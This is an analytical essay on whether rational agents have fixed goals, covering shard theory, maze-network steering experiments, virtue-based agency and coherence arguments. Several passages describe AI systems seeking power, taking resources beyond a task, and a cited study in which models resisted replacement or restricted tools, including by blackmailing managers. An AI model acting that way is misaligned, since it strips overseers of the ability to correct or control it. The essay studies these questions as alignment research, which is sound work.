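Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for instance, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal people. If he is right, nobody could choose an end by considering the means at hand. People would have to have their ends already or acquire them without deliberation.

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued instead, in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), that real deliberation is about which of several ends to pursue. He thought someone with a single clear end has only the technical problem of finding a means to it. Suppose a woman is offered a better job in a city far from her elderly parents. She has to decide how much her career matters compared with her family, and she may have had no settled opinion about this until the offer came.

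David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), noticed that people often begin with a very vague description of what they want, such as an interesting holiday or a satisfying profession. They then have to work out what would count as one, which Wiggins calls "a search for the best specification". If they choose a walking holiday, that is their interesting holiday, rather than a means to it. They can't start looking for means, such as a train ticket, until they have decided what kind of holiday they want.

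Henry Richardson developed this into a theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, one end specifies a vaguer one if anything that achieves the first would also achieve the second, and if the first adds relevant details about what to do, where, when, how or with whom. Making a mushroom risotto for tonight's guests, who love mushrooms, specifies the end of giving them a good dinner. Richardson thinks a specification is reasonable if it helps a person's ends fit together and support each other. People can judge this without first ranking all the possible dinners, and they can revise an end that doesn't fit.

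The cook in the cupboard example is easy to read this way. The host asked for dinner, and a cook who used the contents of the cupboards to build a model railway would have misunderstood the request. Sarasvathy agrees that effectual entrepreneurs have goals, but they are more willing to reshape those goals than to chase means they don't control. She also finds that experts tend to be clear about what they refuse to do and more flexible about what they want.

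Whether a vague goal is just a fixed goal that nobody has stated depends on how much it rules out. Suppose the woman who now gives talks learns that she could double her income by running launderettes. If she would switch at once, money was probably her goal all along, and the lunches and talks were only means to it. But if she would refuse even for much more money, wealth can't explain her choice. A wish to do interesting work might explain why she turned down the launderettes, but not why she gives talks instead of running a restaurant, since both would be interesting. She gives talks because of the customers she happened to meet. With other customers she might have opened the restaurant, and that would have satisfied the same wish.

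We could always explain the choice with an even vaguer goal, such as living well. But almost anything a sane person does could be an attempt to live well, so this goal, like the utility function Shah constructed for his twitching robot, fits the behaviour without helping anyone predict it.

Sometimes it is more natural to say that a person has acquired a new goal. David Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (1994) describes "maieutic" ends, which people achieve by coming to have other ends. A student who wants a career to care about may try medicine and come to care about curing people for its own sake. Her original wish gave her a reason to look for a new final goal. But once she has that goal, curing people isn't a means to having a career, and she might continue unpaid after she retires.

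These possibilities have different implications for the three senses of "fixed goal":

| What the person starts with | Does one utility function over outcomes describe her? | Does she settle her goal before surveying her means? | Does her goal stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definite goal, such as making as much money as possible | Yes, if she cares about nothing else and is consistent about risk | Yes | Yes, though her projects change |
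| A vague goal that she makes specific | Not necessarily: the vague goal may leave many outcomes unranked | Only the vague goal | The vague goal can last while the specific ones change |
| Several goals that conflict | Not until she has decided how they compare, and perhaps not then | Yes, but not how much each one matters | The goals can last while their relative importance changes |
| A wish to find something to care about | Not necessarily | Only the wish | No, but the goal she finds may last |
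| No goal of any kind | Only in the trivial sense that fits any behaviour | No | There is nothing to keep |

The founders in this literature mostly seem to have vague goals that they make specific. A founder may want independence and interesting work for thirty years and start five companies, none of which she planned at the outset. She is a means-driven agent when she chooses each company, but she also has a lasting goal. That goal can explain why she might gather money and contacts that will be useful only after her present company has closed, even though she doesn't yet know what the next company will be.

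## The view that behaviour comes from many context-dependent motivations

A founder's vague goals may last her whole career, but many motivations arise only in certain situations. Someone may not think about ice cream until she walks past the shop, and may be patient with her students but furious with other drivers. Shard theory tries to explain such motivations and predict which ones AI systems will develop.

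AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the research centre where Turner worked, describes human values as shards, which are formed by past rewards and influence decisions in the contexts that trigger them. Pope and Turner began with people but also had AI in mind. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with how people learn during their lives.

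### How rewards could create motivations

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, and an algorithm changes the system so that whatever led to a reward becomes more likely. Shard theory holds that something similar happens in the brain. Pope and Turner's example, which the essay *shard theory is it true for humans* retells, is a baby who enjoys juice:

1. The baby happens to grab a pouch of juice, and the taste produces a reward signal in her brain.
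2. Her brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the juice, so she is more likely to grab the next pouch she sees.
3. Later she gets juice by crawling to a pouch, or by working out where one might be, and her brain strengthens those steps as well.
4. She ends up with a group of habits and plans that lead to juice and become active when something suggests that juice is available. This group is her juice shard.

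A shard can be more sophisticated than a reflex because it may include a search for something out of sight. Usually several shards are active at once, and Pope and Turner compare the way they combine to bidding. Each active shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely, and the agent follows the plan with the most support. The bidding is not literal, since shards are patterns of computation in the brain.

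Turner argued in 2022 that it is usually a mistake to say that the baby really wants reward and that juice is only a means to it. Suppose an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot has been processing information about rubbish and bins, so the training algorithm strengthens the robot's tendency to deal with rubbish. The robot may learn later that the button exists, but by then it already has other motivations, such as putting rubbish away, which pressing the button wouldn't serve.

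According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Whether they do seems to depend on the algorithm. Some systems explicitly search for the actions with the highest predicted reward, whereas Turner mainly had in mind systems that rewards reshape after they act. Turner has since accepted that language models complicate his argument. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about reward, so a language model might have a reward shard among its others.

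### A robot in two corridors

Suppose an office robot has acquired three shards from rewards for clearing litter, delivering letters and helping people. It is carrying a letter and knows there is a can on the floor nearby. It could throw the can away and deliver the letter a minute late, or leave the can and deliver the letter on time.

In the first corridor the can is in plain view and the person waiting for the letter is not. In the second, the can is round a corner and the person is standing in a doorway. The detour takes equally long in both corridors, and the person is equally keen to have the letter. The bids might look like this:

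| Shard | Favours | Bid in the first corridor | Bid in the second corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing litter | Can | 5 | 3 |
| Delivering letters | Letter | 3 | 3 |
| Helping people | Letter | 1 | 4 |
| Result | | Can wins, 5 to 4 | Letter wins, 7 to 3 |

An agent that ranked the two results would choose the same one in both corridors. The robot chooses differently because of what it can see, even though what it sees makes no difference to the results. In symbols, the support for plan p in context c is:

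support(p, c) = w₁(c)·v₁(p) + w₂(c)·v₂(p) + w₃(c)·v₃(p)

Here v is 1 if the shard favours the plan and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the shard's strength in that context. If the weights never changed, the formula would be an ordinary utility function over results. We could still invent a utility function for the robot that ranks what the robot sees as well as what it achieves, as Shah did for his twitching robot, but we would have to know the bids first.

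### The mouse and the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues looked for context-dependent goals inside a real network, which moves a mouse through a maze. Another group, led by Lauro Langosco, had trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes and rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the five-by-five squares at the top right, so the network could earn its reward by learning to find cheese or by learning to head for that corner. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Hubinger suggested using a location in this way in 2019 to get a network to learn the wrong goal.

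When the cheese was not in the corner, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. Always guessing that the mouse would go to the cheese would have been right in 71.4% of them, but a statistical model that used only three distances was right in 82.4%.

One of these distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when this distance was short, even after the researchers allowed for how many steps away the cheese was. A mouse that only wanted to reach cheese quickly would go by the number of steps. The result fits shard theory's prediction that perception triggers a motivation, but the network might just be bad at judging routes. The two goals also don't explain all of the mouse's behaviour,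 since in some mazes it went to neither place.

The researchers then looked inside the network, which has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, about halfway through. They found eleven in which the high numbers moved around with the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's moves, they replaced their contents with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

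The researchers could also steer the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. When they set one to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that the changed number corresponded to. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing the number, which suggests that the network had other ways of finding cheese that the researchers hadn't identified.

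In another experiment, they recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse was moving. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" drew the mouse towards the top-right corner, while subtracting it had no effect. The researchers were surprised that they could weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner at the same time, without the two changes interfering.

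It is less clear whether they had found a motivation. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese, so it may have hidden the cheese without reducing the mouse's attraction to it. The eleven channels may mostly record where the cheese is, while other parts of the network determine how strongly it attracts the mouse.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) supports the more modest reading in a similar network. Simple classifiers could predict with about 99% accuracy whether there was cheese at one particular position from the activity in several of the network's layers. But a network can contain information without acting on it, so this is weaker evidence about goals than the steering experiments.

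### Old goals that survive new training

*Shard Theory*, an early overview, says the research programme aims to explain how the pattern of rewards an agent receives relates to the values it learns. Brown and Young (2026) made some progress on this for simple networks in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 networks to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them again with red or black objects, which produced 96 more networks. They then tested each network in mazes with two objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

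Networks often kept valuing their first goal after a second round of training. One that had learned to value crosses, for example, still tended to pursue them after training on something that wasn't a cross. Old values also made it harder to learn new ones. A network trained to find a red cross and then a red ring came to value redness more, but it valued rings less than it would have if its first goal hadn't been red. Reversing the order of training could therefore produce a network with quite different preferences.

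This is roughly what shard theory would lead us to expect, but Brown and Young's other main result is more encouraging for people who expect coherence. They gave each object a single score, s, and assumed that a network chooses object A over object B with this probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A's score is one point higher, for example, the network should choose it about 73% of the time. For each network, 24 scores summarised its choices across 276 pairs of objects. Brown and Young worked out the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and could then predict the more frequent choice in the rest about 90% of the time. Nobody had trained the networks to be consistent about unfamiliar objects.

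The two maze studies are compatible. Brown and Young tested each pair of objects in 100 mazes and counted the choices, so the effect of the objects' positions mostly averaged out. A mouse that goes for whichever object looks closer might still choose crosses over rings 70% of the time. Its average preferences could be orderly even though its choice in any one maze depended on context.

### Would the shards settle on one goal?

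The robot chose differently in the two corridors because its weights were different in each. If it fixed them at 4 for litter, 3 for letters and 2 for helping people, it would deliver the letter first in both. Some researchers expect a capable agent to do something like fixing its weights as it reflects on its own motivations.

Suppose a woman buys a $4 packet of biscuits every evening because she sees them at the checkout, and throws the packet away unopened every morning because she is thinking about her health. She spends $28 a week and never eats a biscuit. If she notices, she might decide to buy one packet each Saturday and eat it. She would then enjoy some biscuits with little harm to her health, and save $24 a week. A more capable agent would notice more of this waste and make more of these compromises between its aims, until it traded them off at the same rate in every context. It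 would then have one utility function, though probably a complicated one.

Others expect context to keep mattering. The Saturday rule settles how much biscuits matter compared with health, but not how much health matters compared with friendship or a bigger flat. The woman may never need to decide that, and working out how to trade off everything she cares about would take effort. The result may also depend on when she reflects. If she reflects only in the mornings, she might ban biscuits for good. She would then be consistent, but she would be following one motivation over another only because it happened to be active when she made the rule.

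Conflicting influences on behaviour don't always result in a compromise, either. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes an ant with a parasite that every night makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it. The ant's other behaviour helps it survive. Nothing in the ant weighs these two influences against each other, and it would be odd to describe them as negotiating.

Reflection probably removes conflicts that are obvious and damaging. It would have to remove nearly all conflicts to produce a single utility function, and philosophers dispute whether an agent would lose anything by keeping gaps in its preferences. The maze experiments can't show whether reflection goes that far, because the networks don't reflect. Tests of language-model agents are more relevant because these agents can at least reason about conflicting aims.

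### Agents as coalitions

An agent might also resolve its conflicts without acquiring a single utility function. Some theorists think we should model a mind as a coalition of smaller agents, much as a company is a coalition of people. This model is attractive partly because the greatest obstacle to one of an agent's goals is often another of its goals. For example, a parent's goal of writing a book can conflict with their goal of looking after their small children.

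Coalitions can also have sensible preferences that no expected utility maximiser has. Suppose two sisters both want the family's only concert ticket, and their parents think it would be equally good for either to have it. The parents may prefer tossing a coin to simply choosing a daughter, because a toss is fair. But an expected utility maximiser that cares only about who gets the ticket values the toss at:

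½ × U(older sister goes) + ½ × U(younger sister goes)

If the two utilities are equal, the toss is worth the same as either of them, so the maximiser can't prefer it. The parents do prefer it, but they then have to stick to the result even if the loser asks for another toss. Sisters can understand such an agreement and hold their parents to it. It isn't obvious that a shard could do the same, particularly if it is inactive when the agreement matters.

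A good theory of coalitions would have to describe both a coalition and its members, and *Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI safety lacks such a theory. It calls for the same kind of mathematical object at every level. This would rule out a model in which agents vote and the result is merely a contract, because a contract is a different kind of object from the agents.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, go some way towards meeting this demand. They treat an agent as a set of probabilities for different outcomes, where a higher probability means that the agent both expects and favours the outcome. An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. To combine two agents with equal weight, they multiply the square roots of their probabilities and rescale the results to add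 up to 1:

P(o) = √(P₁(o) × P₂(o)) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The combination is a set of probabilities, like each of its members.

Suppose two members are choosing an evening out. The first assigns a probability of 89.9% to a café, 10% to a football match and 0.1% to an opera, and the second swaps the figures for the match and the opera. Their combined distribution gives 97.8% to the café and about 1.1% to each of the others. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20, because the combination almost eliminates the evenings that one of them would hate. If they had averaged their probabilities instead, each member's expected utility would have fallen to −0.56.

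Lee and colleagues prove that every member of some groups can gain in this way when there are at least three possible outcomes, but that two members who disagree can't both gain when there are only two outcomes. For example, if one member gives 60% to going out and the other gives it 90%, the combined figure is somewhere in between, so the first gets more of what it favours and the second gets less. They also prove that simple averaging can never help one member without harming another.

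Averaging is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen member decide, so this result bears on the objection to the coalition view that members might choose a leader at random and let that leader's utility function take over. The coalition would then be an ordinary maximiser again. In this model, at least, members who could all gain by compromising have a good reason not to choose a leader this way. But the model covers only a single step, and for some sets of members, no choice of weights benefits everyone. We therefore can't infer from it whether a coalition would last a month, or whether a trained network contains one.

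### When one shard makes plans

Even if an agent never acquires a single goal, one of its shards might plan ahead and seek power. Suppose the office robot has a week of deliveries to make and a master key would save it a lot of time. Its letter shard bids 4 for taking the caretaker's key without asking. Its shard for helping people bids 6 against, because the caretaker needs the key, so the robot leaves it alone. It might still ask for a copy, which nobody would mind. This would be instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the robot wants access to every room although no shard values access for its own sake.

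As Thorstad argued, an agent's other values can outweigh its reasons to seek power. The robot's other shards provide this limit, but only in contexts that activate them strongly enough. If the robot passes the caretaker's desk at night, when nobody is around, the shard for helping people might bid only 2 against taking the key. The letter shard's bid of 4 would then win, and the robot would take the key.

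Careful planning could make this better or worse. If the robot imagines the caretaker searching for the key the next morning, the thought may activate the shard for helping people, as the real sight would. But if it compares hundreds of plans and picks the one with the most support, it will tend to pick plans that don't activate its other shards, even if no shard motivates it to avoid activating them.

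Time is another limit, since the letter shard has no reason to spend three weeks getting a key for a week's work. This limit matters less if the power is useful to several shards. The key also opens the cleaning cupboard and would let the robot help people who have locked themselves out of their offices, so all three shards might support getting it. After the delivery round, the robot will give the key back only if it has a shard that favours returning things.

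## The view that rational action follows practices and virtues

The office robot gives the key back only if one of its shards favours returning things. A decent colleague usually returns a borrowed key without working out what she could achieve by keeping it. According to Grietzer's essay in The Gradient, rational action is generally more like the colleague's. A mathematician asks what would be good mathematics, and a friend asks what a good friend would do. Neither has to start from a future they want to bring about. If Grietzer is right, the convergence argument starts from a mistaken picture of rational agents.

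### What a practice is

For Grietzer, a practice is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging what people do. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, and his examples include mathematics, art, athletics and friendship. Within a practice, acting well tends to lead to more acting well. A gymnast who practises her flips gets better at them, and an honest talk between friends makes the next one easier.

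Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's attempt to say what makes mathematics good. Tao lists qualities such as elegance, rigour and strong theorems, but thinks the best work is also part of a longer story, building on earlier good work and leading to more. He noticed that mathematics with one of these qualities tends to produce mathematics with the others, and took this as a hint that they are all signs of a single kind of excellence that is harder to define. Grietzer thinks it is artificial to read Tao's observations as advice on how to get as many elegant proofs and strong theorems as possible.

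People can reason about other values in the same way. Suppose a woman values freedom, then learns that free people are healthier and live longer. Grietzer takes these benefits as evidence that she was right to value freedom for its own sake. Similarly, people defend quantum physics by mentioning the technology it led to, but they don't mean that technology is its only point. If the woman instead sorts everything into means and ends, she may decide that freedom was only ever a means to a long and healthy life.

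This reasoning could also imply that power is worth having for its own sake, since power supports health and a long life and makes it easier to get more power. Grietzer partly answers this objection by saying that these connections are only part of what makes something excellent, but he would still need to explain what mathematics has that power lacks.

Grietzer sums up his view in the formula "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics mathematically, and someone who cares about kindness promotes kindness kindly. This is practical only if acting well is also an effective way to bring about more such action, which Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. In mathematics, this means that the best work is also, roughly, the work that does most for future mathematics. He allows for exceptions, such as a billionaire promising research mathematics $100 billion if the mathematician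 Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. In that case, the long division would do more for the subject than any theorem.

The condition compares mathematical work only with other mathematical work, so it doesn't explain why someone who loves mathematics should stick to proofs when robbing a bank to pay for a new institute might do more for mathematics. Grietzer asks us to imagine scientists who spread what they believe to be the truth by fraud, threats and bribery. Science works better when scientists have to submit research that others can judge, because they may be wrong. This is a good reason for fallible agents to restrict themselves. Grietzer admits that it may not deter a "god-like optimizer" that could simulate the whole future of a civilisation, so the argument is weakest for the kind of agent that most worries AI safety researchers.

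### A rule for acting kindly

Grietzer treats kindness as a practice with no subject of its own, since people can do almost anything kindly or unkindly. He proposes a rule for agents that value a quality like this. The agent adds up two numbers for each possible act a and picks the act with the highest total:

V(a) = f(kindness of a) + g(expected total kindness of the agent's later acts, given a)

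Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. So the future matters, but never enough to justify a large sacrifice of kindness now.

Grietzer gives no numbers, but suppose that acts score from 0 to 10 for kindness and that f is the score. Let g(F) = 3F / (F + 100), which approaches 3 as the later kindness F increases. Suppose also that an AI agent runs a food charity, and a lonely, elderly donor has phoned for a chat. The agent could keep him company, or it could frighten him into leaving the charity all his money, which would pay for years of kind acts. It could also end the call a little early to finish a grant application.

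| Act | Kindness now | Expected later kindness | Value under the rule | Total kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the donor company | 8 | 100 | 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 | 108 |
| Frighten the donor | 1 | 900 | 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 | 901 |
| End the call early for the grant | 7 | 600 | 7 + 2.6 = 9.6 | 607 |

An agent that simply maximised total kindness would frighten the donor. Under Grietzer's rule, the agent would finish the grant application, because the loss from a slightly shorter chat is small. It would never frighten the donor, however much kindness the money could fund, because the value of doing so is always below 1 + 3 = 4.

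The agent is still maximising something. Grietzer concedes in a footnote that a utility function can describe this sort of choice, but says that the function looks unnatural because it mixes actions with outcomes. He rules out an agent that ranks futures in a way that hardly depends on what it does itself. Such an agent might frighten one donor to stop a rival charity from frightening two, whereas an agent that followed the rule would refuse, because it would be committing the unkind act itself.

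So the agent has no goal in the sense of an outcome it wants regardless of how that outcome comes about. But it values kindness before it considers its means, and it may value kindness for as long as it exists. In those two senses it has a fixed goal, so the rule supports a weaker claim than the slogan that rational agents have no goals.

The rule also makes the agent's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose the agent learns on Monday that the donor will phone on Tuesday. On Monday, the call is one of its later acts, so it would prefer to frighten him, because that gives a later total of 901 instead of 108. On Tuesday, the call is its present act, so it prefers to be kind. On Monday it might therefore hand the call over to a ruthless fundraiser. The rule prevents this only if the kindness score counts the handover itself as unkind, as a sensible score would.

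A more serious problem is that the rule restricts how an agent gathers power more than whether it does. If two acts are equally kind, g favours the one that will let the agent do more later. A charity agent that was always considerate could keep acquiring money, staff and influence, and every step would conform to the rule.

### Is gathering computing power part of mathematics?

Grietzer raises a version of this problem. He asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI mathematician is doing mathematics when it searches for new papers or "harvests Earth for compute". He thinks an AI that promoted mathematics mathematically would want to affect the future only through excellent work, but that doesn't determine what it may do to prepare for its next proof.

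His first answer is to separate a practice from the "support practices" that maintain it. A couples' therapist helps a relationship without being part of it, and has her own professional standards. Likewise, the AI mathematician could leave the computers to a university's computing department, which has a budget and other users to consider. This seems sensible, but it moves the problem elsewhere. MacIntyre thought that practices can't survive for long without institutions, which have to acquire money and are organised around power and status. If he was right, support practices are exactly where we should expect power-seeking.

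Grietzer acknowledges that a marriage-therapist AI on Mars might look after one couple well while stripping the Earth for computing power to become an even better therapist. His second answer is that agents should carry out every practice kindly, honestly, peacefully, accountably and so on. These virtues apply everywhere, so they also protect people outside the practice.

This handles the extreme case, since nobody could strip the Earth kindly, but what it rules out in milder cases is less clear. Suppose the AI mathematician buys a quarter of the world's computer chips, honestly and at the market price, and no single purchase seems unkind. Accountability probably helps most here, because an accountable agent has to let other people say no. Agents can also redescribe their actions as virtuous. For example, a ruler who wants a neighbour's land may decide that the neighbour broke a promise,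 so taking the land is just.

Grietzer accepts that people in a practice need some resources. Someone who wants to become a great actor could first become President of the United States, since great directors would then be interested in her. Or she could start in a regional theatre, act well, and get invited to work with better directors, gaining skills and a reputation that are useful mainly for acting. Grietzer thinks training could produce agents that take the second route only if good work usually earns enough resources to make up for not seeking power more generally. That may be true of acting, but it would not be true of mathematics if the best results went to whoever had the most computers.

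### Do virtues prevent power-seeking?

In 2025, people interested in AI safety debated online whether instrumental convergence applies to agents that want to have a certain character rather than bring about a certain outcome. One side gave the example of an AI that wants to be a good friend. If it organises a birthday party, it may predict who can come and compare venues, just as an agent with a goal would. But the planning serves the friendship, and there is no obvious reason why taking over the world would be the best way to be a good friend. The argument also applies to traits that aren't virtues, such as being sarcastic.

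Critics replied that virtues don't produce plans by themselves. The general method for pursuing a goal is to predict what each action would lead to and choose the one with the best result, but it isn't clear what the equivalent method for loyalty would be. A programmer could write down what a loyal friend does in each situation. The program would have no tendency to seek power, but she would need a new rule for every new situation. If she instead gave a task such as planning a party to a planner that pursues goals, she would have to make sure the planner didn't go too far, which is already the problem of building a safe AI for limited tasks.

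Grietzer's rule is one answer to the demand for a recipe, since it turns predictions about kindness into choices. But it moves much of the difficulty to the kindness score, which has to be accurate even in situations nobody has thought of.

Other critics argued that any capable agent has to pursue subgoals, whatever motivates it. Intelligence is useful largely because the same few things, such as knowledge and money, help with many tasks. More power would also usually let an agent act more virtuously. An AI that wanted to be everyone's equal partner might seize power to make everyone equal.

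The first part of this reply is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish much. An agent that books a room for a party has pursued a subgoal without becoming dangerous. The equal partner is more worrying, but the equality it wants is an outcome. An agent that wanted to treat people as equals would have to do so even while gathering power. Much therefore depends on whether an agent acts virtuously now or tries to maximise how virtuous it can be later. Grietzer's agent does some of each, but gives more weight to acting virtuously now.

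### Training language models to be virtuous

In a comment on *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, Grietzer's newsletter post introducing the essay, a reader asks why acting this way should come naturally to a machine. The reader argues that if a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is no help. This objection would be strong if the machine were a chess program, but language models are different because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about kindness and honesty.

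*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a small language model could pick up an ethical outlook from narrow training. The researchers trained copies of the model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 answers to one type of harmful request, such as requests for help with harassment. Another model had revised the second group of answers to fit a particular ethical theory. The trained models became safer in general and tended to agree with statements typical of their theory, which their training had never mentioned. This supports the idea that virtues are a natural target for training. But the training also worked for consequentialism and duty-based ethics, so the result doesn't favour virtues over goals.

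Training models to be virtuous may not make their aims modest, either. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) describes models trained on one of three sets of principles: a set based on Aristotle that encouraged excellence, honesty and justice; a set that told the model to accept human authority; and a general mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers asked the models whether they would make each of 779 statements about matters such as wanting power, improving themselves and escaping human oversight. The Aristotelian models gave the most worrying answers, and the models trained to accept human authority gave the least worrying. Giving a general-purpose model extra Aristotelian training made its answers more worrying.

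They also put larger models in 240 imaginary workplaces, where each model read in its inbox that the organisation planned to do something like replace it or restrict its tools. The Aristotelian models acted against such plans more often than the obedient models did. But an agent that does whatever the authorities want is easy to misuse, and the Aristotelian models were much better at refusing to help people do harm.

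These results are a problem for anyone who thinks that virtue in general makes AI safe, but less so for Grietzer. The Aristotelian principles also included valuing one's own autonomy and dignity, so it is unsurprising that the models defended themselves. Principles of kindness and accountability might have had a different effect. The workplace test also counted a model as resisting whether it blackmailed managers or merely asked them to reconsider, and a model that asks them to reconsider isn't necessarily seeking power.

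### Doing what someone like me would do

Models like these may not need a theory of virtue to act without a fixed goal. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, suggest that people mostly do what seems appropriate. They take up an idea from James March and Johan Olsen, two of the theorists behind the garbage-can model. On this account, people act as if they had answered three questions:

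1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. Who am I?
3. What does someone like me do in a situation like this?

Leibo and colleagues model a person as having something like a language model in her head, which completes patterns learned from her culture. Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. These predictions don't require first giving her a utility function for fruit.

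Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, extend the idea to rational choice. They argue that people learn to list options, predict their consequences and pick the best one where others expect it. A manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble, but a father who produced one before hugging his daughter would seem odd. Preferences also come from this process. Someone who thinks of herself as a rock fan infers this from her past and her friends, and in a few years she may infer something different.

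People can be very competent in this way. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who hunt much of their food. The experts made bows that worked, but they didn't understand some of the design trade-offs and often explained their choices by saying that the elders had taught them to do it that way. This is good evidence that skilled action doesn't require anyone to calculate the best means to an end. It is weaker evidence about new problems, because generations of hunters had already worked out which bows were good.

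Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rational-choice theory because it explains the same behaviour without assuming that people maximise anything. But it assumes a network that has absorbed most of a culture, including what its people want and how they get it. That is a large assumption, so the theory may be more realistic without being simpler.

If the theory is true of AI agents, whether they seek power will depend on the role they are playing. A chief executive may well try to take over other companies, but a librarian doesn't normally try to take over other libraries. Leibo and colleagues say that if an agent's context includes the goal of maximising quarterly profits, it will go on to do the sort of thing businesses do to maximise profits. It would then gather resources much as a fixed-goal agent would, at least until its context changed. A role may also come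 with limits. An honest treasurer, for example, doesn't steal even when stealing would help the firm. An AI agent's answer to the second question therefore matters a great deal, and many of the stories that language models learn from set a bad example, because the AIs in them take over the world.

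## Must an agent have fixed preferences to avoid losing out?

An agent that plays roles may want one thing as a treasurer and another as a librarian. The preferences of agents driven by shards, or by the means at hand, may change just as much. According to the coherence argument, such agents will accept avoidable losses unless one consistent set of preferences fits all their choices.

Writers who make this argument often cite a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability, and it has four axioms:

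- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It has no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would get the same thing otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

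Someone who prefers tea to coffee satisfies independence only if she also prefers a 10% chance of tea to a 10% chance of coffee. Someone who wouldn't accept even the tiniest risk of death for a better holiday violates continuity.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function U represents them. This means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high:

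Σ p_X(o) × U(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) × U(o)

Here p_X(o) is the probability that X gives outcome o, and the sums are over all outcomes. The theorem gives a way to describe agents that satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't show that any agent will satisfy them, or that an agent that doesn't will lose anything.

Thornley reviewed the other theorems cited for the coherence argument and found that none fills this gap. Some are also about how to represent agents that satisfy certain axioms. "Dutch book" theorems do show that an agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they place no limits on its preferences. Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the need to avoid losses but, as Thornley points out, ignored completeness and continuity.

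People use money pumps to show that agents who violate the axioms lose out. These arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent makes a series of choices.

### Paying to go round in circles

The classic money pump dates from 1955. In the version that Gustafsson (2022) tells in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean has three contracts for a new academic:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
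|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The academic would give up $500 for the next rank up, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she thinks $1,000 is too much to give up for prestige, so she prefers C to A. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start the same trades again.

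She can avoid the loss if she knows what the dean will offer. She can foresee that she would pay to swap B for A, so accepting B means ending up with A and $60 less. She would rather stop at C, having made an ordinary purchase: $20 for a contract she preferred to her old one.

Gustafsson describes another pump that works even if she plans ahead. The dean tells her that he will make up to three offers and stop as soon as she accepts one:

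1. She can pay $20 to keep A.
2. She can swap A for B for free.
3. She can swap A for C for free.

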